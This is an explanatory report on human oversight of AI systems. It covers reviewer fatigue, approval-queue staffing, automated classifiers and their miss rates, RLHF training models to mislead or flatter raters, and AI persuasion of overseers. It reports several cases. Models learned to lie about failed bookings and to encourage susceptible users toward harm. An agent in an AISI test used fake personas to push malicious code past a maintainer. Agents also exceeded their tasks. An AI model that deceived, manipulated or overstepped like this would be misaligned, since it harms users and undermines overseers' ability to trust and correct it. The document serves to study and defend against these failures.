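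Public software projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes that did, though this gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor. Among people who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In popular projects, 61% of agent-written changes had no recorded review, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), but some maintainers may have read them without leaving a comment.

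Using AI to review code creates some new checking for people. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers checked whether AI-written review comments were valid. The results did not support the idea that AI review solves the problem of review volume.

Supervising AI also seems to be tiring. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 US workers for *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, and 14% of those who used AI reported "brain fry", a kind of mental fatigue, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that workers whose AI tasks needed more oversight described 14% more mental effort, 12% more fatigue and 19% more information overload. Among those with "brain fry", 34% intended to leave their employer, against 25% of the others, and losing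 experienced reviewers would be a problem in itself. The data are self-reported, and demanding jobs may involve both more AI and more fatigue. The figures also do not establish that tired workers missed more errors.

### Does overseeing degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI makes people less able to oversee it. They start from Bainbridge's irony of automation and add that agents are harder to oversee than earlier software, because users have to track a multi-step plan while doing their own work. Approvals from tired reviewers can also feed back into training, so that models learn to produce whatever people approve without careful review.

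This position paper draws on other people's research and combines two kinds of decline: tiredness, which should pass with rest, and a loss of skill over months or years, which rest cannot reverse. Anthropic's drop from 17% to 5% concerns only a single session, so it is much better evidence of tiredness than of lost skill.

Mitchell and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that people will adapt to agents as they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while a plan is under way. They also argue that agents change too quickly for people to catch up, and cite workers' reports of failing attention and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. The first reason is the strongest. The essay study involved a very different task from reviewing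 an agent's commands.

People do adapt in some ways, perhaps by moving their attention to where it is useful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic usage data in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. But people can only adapt to failures they notice. One user Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed stopped checking once the AI had done well for a while, and another started checking more after the AI cited an article that did not exist.

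Mitchell and colleagues sort their remedies into six groups:

- friction, such as having reviewers record their own view first or asking what evidence would change their mind;
- better-designed decisions, such as reserving approval for important actions and grouping related ones;
- monitoring of the reviewers, including planted errors and checks on whether review times are falling;
- training, including regular practice at the task without AI;
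- workload limits, such as breaks, rotation and shared shifts;
- roles that give the job to people with the right expertise, who do not benefit from approving and have no output targets that punish scrutiny.

They recommend combining several of these ideas but did not test the combination. Most of the ideas come from research on other kinds of work.

### Choosing between the remedies

Breaks and rotation suit long watches best. Mackworth's volunteers kept up their performance when they alternated half an hour on watch with half an hour off. European Union rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing, followed by at least 10 minutes away from the images. But a break can only restore the attention someone had at the start, which in Anthropic's experiment would have meant a catch rate of about 17%.

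Reviewers can help counter automation bias by recording their own view before seeing the system's recommendation. A benefits officer, for example, would decide a claim first, so the recommendation could not influence her decision, and the agency would learn how often she and the system disagree. This takes as long as deciding the claim unaided, so an agency might reserve it for the most serious claims and a random sample of the rest. The method is poorly suited to an agent's request to run a command, because the reviewer has no view until she sees the request.

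Asking for fewer, larger decisions reduces both repetition and volume. A user who reviews a plan at the start can object to the whole approach before any small prompts arrive. But the agent may depart from a sound plan, and several steps that each look harmless can together cause harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The final request looks acceptable because the recipient and the tool are both allowed.

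An experiment with 80 volunteers tested different ways of presenting approval requests. With a short description of the action, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. With the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5%. With a display that linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, they approved 24.2%, although the difference between the last two results could be due to chance. The better displays also took longer to read, and with them people rejected slightly more legitimate requests.

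Cutting the number of prompts does not by itself make people more careful. Yan let one group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. After statistical adjustment, this group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who had to decide on every action. A system that infers rules from past approvals could do even worse. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference.

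Automated screening has the largest measured effect, but that effect depends on what happens to the actions it flags. In another of Yan's groups, an AI model let 8 of 18 actions through and referred 10 to the person, including all seven that went beyond the task. People approved those seven 46% of the time. Blocking all 10 referred actions would have stopped all seven, but also three that the task required. Claude Code's classifier blocks what it flags, and the agent then usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval.

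For an agent that makes many small requests, the best arrangement on this evidence is to let a classifier block actions itself and have people approve plans and a short list of irreversible actions. Breaks are worth adding wherever someone monitors a system for long periods. At a benefits office, where each case calls for judgement, it makes more sense to cut the caseload and have officers record their own view on some claims.

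### How many reviewers a queue needs

The number of reviewers an organisation needs follows from a simple formula:

reviewers = requests per day × share that reaches a person × seconds per review ÷ seconds each person spends reviewing per day

Suppose an organisation's agents make 10,000 requests a day and each reviewer spends four hours a day on them, with breaks and other work in between. The first three review times below come from the experiments. The last two rows assume that a classifier refers 2% of requests to a person, who spends five minutes on each.

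| Arrangement | Requests reaching a person | Time for each review | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-language prompts (Yan) | 10,000 | 8 seconds | 6 |
| Short description of the action (Hossain and colleagues) | 10,000 | 16 seconds | 12 |
| Linked steps and combined effect (Hossain and colleagues) | 10,000 | 33 seconds | 23 |
| Classifier refers 2% | 200 | 5 minutes | 5 |
| Classifier refers 2%, two people review each | 200 | 5 minutes per person | 9 |

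So about the same number of people can spend eight seconds on every request or five minutes on one in every 50. With the second option, reviewers miss any bad request the classifier fails to flag, because nobody looks at the other 9,800.

These numbers are somewhat low. They use median decision times from Hossain and colleagues, and a few long decisions would raise the average. They also leave no slack for busy hours or sick leave. Keeping reviewers occupied for only 80% of their review time would require a quarter more people. The 23 reviewers might also catch a smaller share of unsafe requests than the volunteers did, because half of the requests in that experiment were unsafe and people do worse when dangerous requests are rare.

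The same formula can also give the time available for each request, which can show that a check cannot work. With three reviewers, the organisation in this example has 4.3 seconds for each request. If reading a request properly takes half a minute, training will not close the gap, and the organisation has to send reviewers fewer requests or hire more reviewers. It should count only reviewers who are qualified to decide. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* reports that Amazon has asked senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Under a rule like that, the number of senior engineers limits how many changes can be properly reviewed.

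### What a classifier cannot replace

A classifier has to infer what the user wanted, which the user already knows. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than an employee intended. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a code change has not asked it to overwrite the project's history.

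Some of those 52 actions were discovered because an employee had refused them. The 1,053 testers had much less chance to contribute this kind of knowledge, because they were not working on their own projects. The finding that people add only half a percentage point may therefore understate what an attentive user adds in her own work.

The classifier also has less information than a person could have. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and the results of its commands from the classifier, so that neither the agent's arguments nor text on a malicious web page can lead it to approve an action. As a result, the classifier cannot always determine whether the agent has picked the right target. If a user asks an agent to cancel "my job" and the agent chooses one with a similar name, the classifier cannot look up whose job it is.

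When thousands of users rely on one classifier, a weakness in it affects all of them, and attackers can search for that weakness. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. It also acknowledged in the earlier post that someone who already checks every action carefully may be worse off with the classifier.

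Finally, a classifier is built to detect the dangers its designers described. At the benefits office, it might stop every letter based on a duplicated payslip, but it would not flag that refusals which were correct under the rules were leaving carers without money for months. An officer who reads the files might notice and report that, if she has few enough to read.

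## When AI learns to please the people who rate it

If a benefits officer approves a wrong refusal, one claimant loses money. If the software supplier then uses the officer's decisions as training data, the refusal also becomes an example of good work, and the next version of the system may produce more like it, even if nobody intends this. Training on approval can only use the judgements people gave, including those made when they were tired, hurried or flattered.

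### How RLHF works

RLHF, the method of training on human ratings, starts with a language model that can already write fluent answers. It then usually goes as follows:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater marks the better one.
2. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, which scores any answer according to how well raters would probably like it.
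3. The language model writes many new answers and the reward model scores them. An algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.
4. Developers collect fresh ratings and may repeat the process.

The third step uses a reward model because people could not rate answers fast enough. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and how the reward model scores it. Training raises the score, which approximates approval, and approval is only a rough guide to correctness.

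Companies now also train on AI-generated feedback and written principles, but human feedback still has a central role, according to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*

### A rater who cannot check the answer

Suppose a model answers difficult tax questions. Half of its answers sound confident and half sound cautious, and both kinds are right 60% of the time. The rater doesn't know tax law. Given one of each, she picks the confident answer 70% of the time.

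Reward models commonly assume that a rater's choice depends on the difference between two scores:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

To reproduce her 70%, the reward model has to score confident answers higher by ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. Training then maximises the average score minus β times the distance from the original model, so a smaller β allows a bigger change. If training works perfectly, the result is:

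new odds of a confident answer = old odds × e^(0.85 ÷ β)

The old odds are 1 to 1, which gives these results:

| Training | Confident answers | How often the rater prefers the model to the original | Correct answers | Answers both confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| β = 1 | 70% | 54% | 60% | 28% |
| β = 0.5 | 84% | 57% | 60% | 34% |
| β = 0.25 | 97% | 59% | 60% | 39% |

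The model gets better with every row if judged by the rater's choices, but its accuracy stays the same, and the share of answers that are confident and wrong almost doubles from the first row to the last.

The rater has some reason to favour answers that sound sure, since people who sound sure often do know more. But training can make a model sound sure without making it more accurate, and then its tone is no longer a useful clue. If she could recognise some of the wrong answers, her choices would also push the model towards accuracy. How badly training goes wrong therefore depends on how much of the answer raters can check.

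### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested for this effect in human evaluators. They trained two small language models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write short programs. They paid 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, and 10 students who knew the programming language, to judge whether the outputs were correct. Evaluators had three minutes for each question or ten for each program, earned more for correct verdicts, and did not know whether an output came from a model before or after RLHF.

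Approval rose in all three of their set-ups, while correctness barely increased:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, simple automated tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

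In the first set-up, evaluators ended up doing worse than random guessing, even though they had not put in less effort. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on outputs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The outputs had become harder to judge. The trained model's wrong programs were more tangled, so evaluators gave up following the logic and relied on their own quick tests, which those programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. On the reading task, the original model's explanations sometimes supported one answer and then switched to the other, which revealed the error. The trained model's explanations were more consistent and contained more plausible made-up evidence.

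The most quoted result, on programming, needs a caveat because no rater supplied the reward. Wen and colleagues instead rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available, because evaluators in their pilot had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. This reward's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the evaluators' correlation with each other (0.63). It was still only a stand-in for raters, though, and both models were tiny by current standards.

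When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded only correct outputs, correctness improved and evaluators were much less likely to accept wrong outputs. The problem therefore seems to have come from the gap between what evaluators approve and what is correct, not from RLHF itself.

### Harm aimed at the users who reward it

Chatbot companies can also train on feedback from ordinary users, such as clicks on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. This feedback is free and reflects what customers like. But unlike a paid rater, a user often tells the model a lot about herself before she rates it.

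In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on feedback from users played by other AI models. In one setting, a user asked for a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, simulated users in a therapy-like chat said they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft. When users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them.

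Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible in this way. The trained model still encouraged those users but gave the others appropriate advice. A model that can tell the two groups apart gets the most reward by doing this, because exploiting the 2% doesn't reduce the reward it gets from the other 98%.

Standard tests would have missed the bad behaviour because their questions did not contain the personal details that set it off. On public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery), the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as before training. Williams and colleagues conclude that someone has to inspect outputs on the kind of conversations used in training, which usually only the developer can do. An outside auditor with access to the model but not to those conversations could easily approve the model.

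The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. Some were explicitly described as gullible, although the result held without such statements. Real vulnerable users may be harder to identify and may not reward harmful encouragement as reliably.

Williams and colleagues also found harmful behaviour after similar training in Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The evidence from newer commercial systems is less direct. Sharma and colleagues used a preference model the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained by Anthropic to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts. The prompts invited the answering model to confirm dubious beliefs or make personal decisions for the user. Picking the highest-scoring answers changed the share that did so only slightly. Carefully built preference data thus avoided the strong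 push towards harm that came from simulated users' feedback, but did little to reduce harmful answers. Sharma and colleagues did not retrain a model or include a susceptible minority of users, so their test does not show whether a newer model would learn to target such users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

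OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made other changes, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. It did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

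Before OpenAI released the update, automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It followed the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. User approval had helped to shape the model, so using it again to help decide on the release could not reveal the sycophancy it had caused.

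The flattery was blatant enough for people to mock it, and public complaints led to a correction within days. A model that misled people more subtly could have stayed in use much longer.

### Why users give flattery good marks

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models' replies contradicted that verdict in 51% of cases. One writer had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The Decoder reports that the top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o's reply called the intention to clean up "commendable".

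Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half of them, chosen at random, got a version instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Compared with the other half, they felt more in the right (by about one point on a seven-point scale) and were less willing to apologise or make amends (by half a point). They also rated the quality of the answers 9% higher and were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again.

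The other half talked to a chatbot instructed to treat what they had done as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The experiment therefore compares flattery with criticism rather than with neutral responses, and some of the difference in ratings may come from people disliking an unfair critic. Cheng and colleagues (2026) later published an expanded version in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and again found that one conversation could reduce people's willingness to take responsibility.

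Participants described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. This may be the most worrying detail for oversight, because people who can't tell that an answer is flattering them can't correct for the flattery when they rate it.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in real use. They had AI models classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for three risks: that the conversation could distort the user's beliefs about reality, that the user was handing over moral judgements, or that they were handing over personal decisions and actions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In some of these, Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Moderate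 or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

These figures mostly measure risk. Users showed signs of having actually adopted a false belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. Both are probably underestimates, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly.

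Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only when users had visibly acted or made judgments that went against their own values, which many of them regretted.

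This doesn't prove that users liked the distortion itself, because their ratings covered whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a better answer. The classifiers also made mistakes, and Anthropic employees led this study of Anthropic's product. Still, if users had noticed the distortion and disliked it, their ratings should have been lower.

### The loop from weak approvals to training

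Mitchell and colleagues connect these findings to tired reviewers. A tired reviewer approves a plan because its summary is fluent, and the developer counts the approval as a success and trains on it. The next version writes smoother summaries and raises fewer doubts. Reviewers then have less reason to look closely, and their approvals become weaker still. Mitchell and colleagues offer this as an argument, with evidence for several of the links, but they did not measure the whole loop.

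Some of this can happen even if reviewers stay as attentive as ever. Suppose a benefits system makes 20 errors in every 1,000 recommendations. Ten are easy to see, and the officer catches nine of them. Ten are hidden, such as a missing payslip, and she catches one. The supplier trains the system on her rejections, which removes eight of the easy errors and none of the hidden ones:

| Per 1,000 recommendations | Before training | After training |
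|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 10 | 2 |
| Hidden errors | 10 | 10 |
| Errors the officer catches | 10 | 2.8 |
| Errors that reach claimants | 10 | 9.2 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 23% |

Claimants suffer only 8% fewer errors, but her rejections fall by 72%, which will probably lead her manager to conclude that the system has improved greatly. Her catch rate has halved, although she works as she did before, because training has removed the errors she was good at catching. Testing her with an old set of seeded errors would not reveal the drop, because that set would still contain many errors that are easy to catch.

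### What preference training gets right

Defenders of preference training can point out that the system in this example did improve, making 12 errors instead of 20. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that preference-trained models invented information about half as often as the original GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising (21% against 41%), and produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful.

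Even the studies of how human feedback goes wrong contain evidence that it helps. Williams and colleagues started with a safety-trained model that behaved well in almost all their settings until they trained it on bad feedback. OpenAI's main reward signal had restrained GPT-4o before the company weakened that signal. Dropping human feedback altogether would therefore bring back many faults that people can easily recognise, such as insults and made-up facts in a short summary.

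The defence is weaker for faults that raters can't see. Mitchell and colleagues accept preference training as part of an oversight system, provided someone checks the approvals against an independent measure. This seems right, but it leaves open which measure to use and who pays for it.

### Countermeasures and their costs

**Checking ratings against outcomes** has the best direct evidence, because Wen and colleagues' models misled people far less when they were rewarded for being correct. It also takes a lot of work. The study's correct answers came from several people working without a time limit, and each program had an average of 34 tests. On the reading task, the model trained this way gave less convincing explanations, so evaluators were unsure more often. Uncertainty is better than false confidence, but it doesn't help a reviewer who needs a good explanation.

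Many decisions have no known correct answer to check them against, and the outcomes an organisation happens to record can be misleading. A benefits agency might use successful appeals to identify its errors, but it would miss wrong payments and any wrong refusals that claimants didn't have the energy to fight. Re-examining a small random sample of decisions, as in a test of reviewers, would be slower but fairer.

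**Expert raters** can check more, but expertise and time are not enough if the evidence is missing. One of Wen and colleagues' reward models was trained on judgments from people with no time limit, yet answers from the model trained with it still misled evaluators. Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different skill, so the benefit of paying for experts remains uncertain. In the GPT-4o case, the experts noticed something that did not show up in the user data, but OpenAI gave the user data more weight.

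**Assisted raters** get help from another AI system, which might criticise an answer, write tests for it or argue the other side. This costs less than hiring experts. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have seldom tested such help on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that matter here. Williams and colleagues tried a related approach, in which an AI judge removed harmful conversations before training. This often reduced harm, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about tickets and began steering users away from booking, which was harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety examples helped less. Even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, much of the harmful behaviour remained, while benchmark scores improved.

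**Delayed ratings** let people learn what happened before they judge. The user whose ticket does not exist will find out at the airport. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained models on feedback given after a simulation of the consequences, and people in their user study achieved their goals more often than with ordinary RLHF. Waiting for real consequences is slow, and many users will never come back to give a rating. Sharma and colleagues' data also suggest that delay helps only if people eventually learn the truth, since people who regretted an action gave low ratings but people who had come to believe something false did not.

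**Leaving out approval signals** takes little effort and removes the model's incentive to win approval from the people who give them. But a thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, and a developer who ignores it loses a warning. A reasonable compromise is to use these ratings to choose which conversations experts should examine, without using them to reward the model. This is a judgement based on the cases above, as none of these studies tested it.

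A benefits agency can't redesign its supplier's training, but it can specify in the contract whether the supplier may train on officers' decisions. It can also require notice before each update, so that it can test its officers again with new seeded errors.

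## Protecting decision-makers from AI persuasion

Suppose the benefits officer has spotted the double-counted wages and blocked the refusal. If she can type questions to the system, it can defend its recommendation, and she may withdraw a correct objection. People could also use AI to persuade decision-makers. For example, a supplier could use it to convince an auditor to drop a finding. Persuasion isn't always manipulation, and an officer should change her mind when given a good reason. The danger depends on how persuasive AI is and on whether it is less persuasive when it is wrong.

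### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations, and published their plans for each experiment before collecting data (preregistration).

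In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The researchers instructed the AI models to persuade by providing information, and measured the effect against a chat about a neutral topic.

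The human persuaders had strong incentives. One group consisted of the best performers among 1,154 members of the public in a persuasion tournament. Another consisted of debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000. AI still beat every group:

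| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, against 24% to 34% after talking to the human groups.

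Coaching did not close the gap. For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. Debaters trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after.

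In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Most of the effect on attitudes wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The effect on donations had disappeared too. This fading doesn't protect an officer approving a payment, because the money leaves while she is still convinced. A regulator who takes months over a decision gives the effect more time to fade, but nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations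 with the same system would sustain it.

### Shorter and slower messages

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited one version of the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

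The likely explanation is the amount of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell when claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

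This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the restriction's effect, because the researchers did not vary the number of claims separately. They also changed length and speed together, so an organisation that limits only one can't assume it will get the same result.

A limit on the length of an AI's messages is simple to impose, and it makes the AI's claims easier to check. If an officer needs one minute to check each claim, 37 claims take 37 minutes and 12 take 12. But the limit removed only about 4 of the 14 points by which the AI had been shifting opinions, and the restricted AI was still about as persuasive as a coached championship debater. The limit also has to cover the whole exchange. The experiment allowed at most ten turns, but an agent that can send any number of short messages could make as many claims as before.

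### How far this applies to overseers

These experiments do not show that AI could talk a trained overseer out of a justified objection. The participants were members of the public giving opinions on policy, often on questions with no right answer, and nothing depended on their ratings. An officer has payslips to consult and a duty to the claimant. She also knows she is talking to a machine, which isn't normally instructed to persuade her. A shift of 13 points on an opinion scale does not mean that 13% of officers would change their decision.

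Knowledge of the issue offered a little protection. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew a lot about it and 7.0 points among those who knew little. Overseers are also vulnerable in ways the participants were not, because they have other cases waiting and are used to trusting a system that is usually right.

Direct studies of persuasion aimed at auditors, evaluators or other overseers are scarce. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) write that the threat is acknowledged but "not yet systematically studied". They asked eight researchers about scenarios in which a misaligned AI system (one pursuing goals its developers did not intend) tries to influence staff at an AI company. On average, the researchers estimated that such a system would raise the chance of a harmful decision by 20 to 30 percentage points. The estimates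 varied widely. For an engineer deciding whether to accept vulnerable code, one researcher estimated an increase of less than 5 points, reasoning that automated monitors would find the flaw anyway, while others estimated more than 30. Levy and colleagues designed experiments to measure the effect but have not yet run them on people.

The closest study of professionals at work involved 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that when the consultants challenged an AI model's analysis, the model defended its answer more strongly instead of reconsidering. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model produced large volumes of unrequested analysis, which fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding about the number of claims. Hila Lifshitz, a co-author of the study, told MIT Sloan that "the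 entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised."

That goes further than the evidence. The education writer Stephen Downes points out that the model was a 2023 version of GPT-4 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If the task had none, a model that defends its view is not necessarily misleading anyone. The finding also describes how the model replied, not how often consultants wrongly gave in.

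Experiments on questions with right answers come closer to an overseer's task. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models tried to change the minds of people who disagreed with them. In first trials, the models succeeded 82% of the time when arguing for the true answer and 60% when arguing for a false one. In final trials, the rates were 81% and 78%, a difference that could be due to chance. So people had a limited ability to tell good arguments from bad ones, and it may not last.

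### The open-source maintainer

In late July 2026, AISI was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge when one of them tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Nobody had told the agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, to deceive anyone, but it used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

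A student in Texas, Sinan Can Demir, had noticed the code and posted a warning. Two accounts, both run by the agent, replied that he was mistaken. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'* reports that Demir told Reuters their arguments made him "second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude for a second opinion. Claude confirmed his suspicion, and he held firm.

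AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs. Marchandon, Satter and O'Hare report in *Comment un étudiant texan a dénoncé une tentative de piratage* that Anthropic described the conditions as unrepresentative of its production models. AISI can't yet say whether the agent understood it was dealing with real people.

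One refusal does not show how often people would refuse, and AISI describes the margin in several of these cases as narrow because it depended on human vigilance. But the case does suggest what helped. Anyone could examine the disputed code, so Demir did not have to decide whose explanation sounded better. He also sought advice outside the conversation. He was perhaps fortunate that it was good, since Claude and the agent's model came from the same company and could have shared a blind spot. The second account's support confirmed nothing, because the same agent controlled both accounts. An organisation that requires two approvals therefore has to know that they come from two real people.

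### Other protections

**A second reviewer** helps only to the extent that the two reviewers judge independently. Suppose a false argument has a 60% chance of persuading any one reviewer, as in the first trials above, and an objection stands unless both reviewers drop it. If they judge independently, the false argument succeeds 36% of the time. If both read the same explanation and fall for the same flaw, it still succeeds 60% of the time. It therefore makes sense for the second reviewer to see the evidence and the first reviewer's objection, but not the system's defence, and for the two to discuss the case away from the system. Levy and colleagues recommend that several people authorise the most sensitive decisions, but did not test this. A second reviewer also blocks some true arguments. If a true argument has an 82% chance of persuading each reviewer, it would persuade two independent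 reviewers only 67% of the time.

**Criteria fixed in advance** limit what can change a decision. A benefits office could let an officer withdraw an objection about income only if a payslip or an employer's letter confirms the figure, so a long explanation without a document would change nothing. The office should also bar anyone from changing a criterion while deciding a case that depends on it, or the system could argue against the criterion itself. There seem to be no experiments on whether this protects people from AI persuasion, so the case for it rests on reasoning. Criteria are also hardest to write for fuzzier decisions, where one researcher surveyed by Levy and colleagues suggested people are easier to sway.

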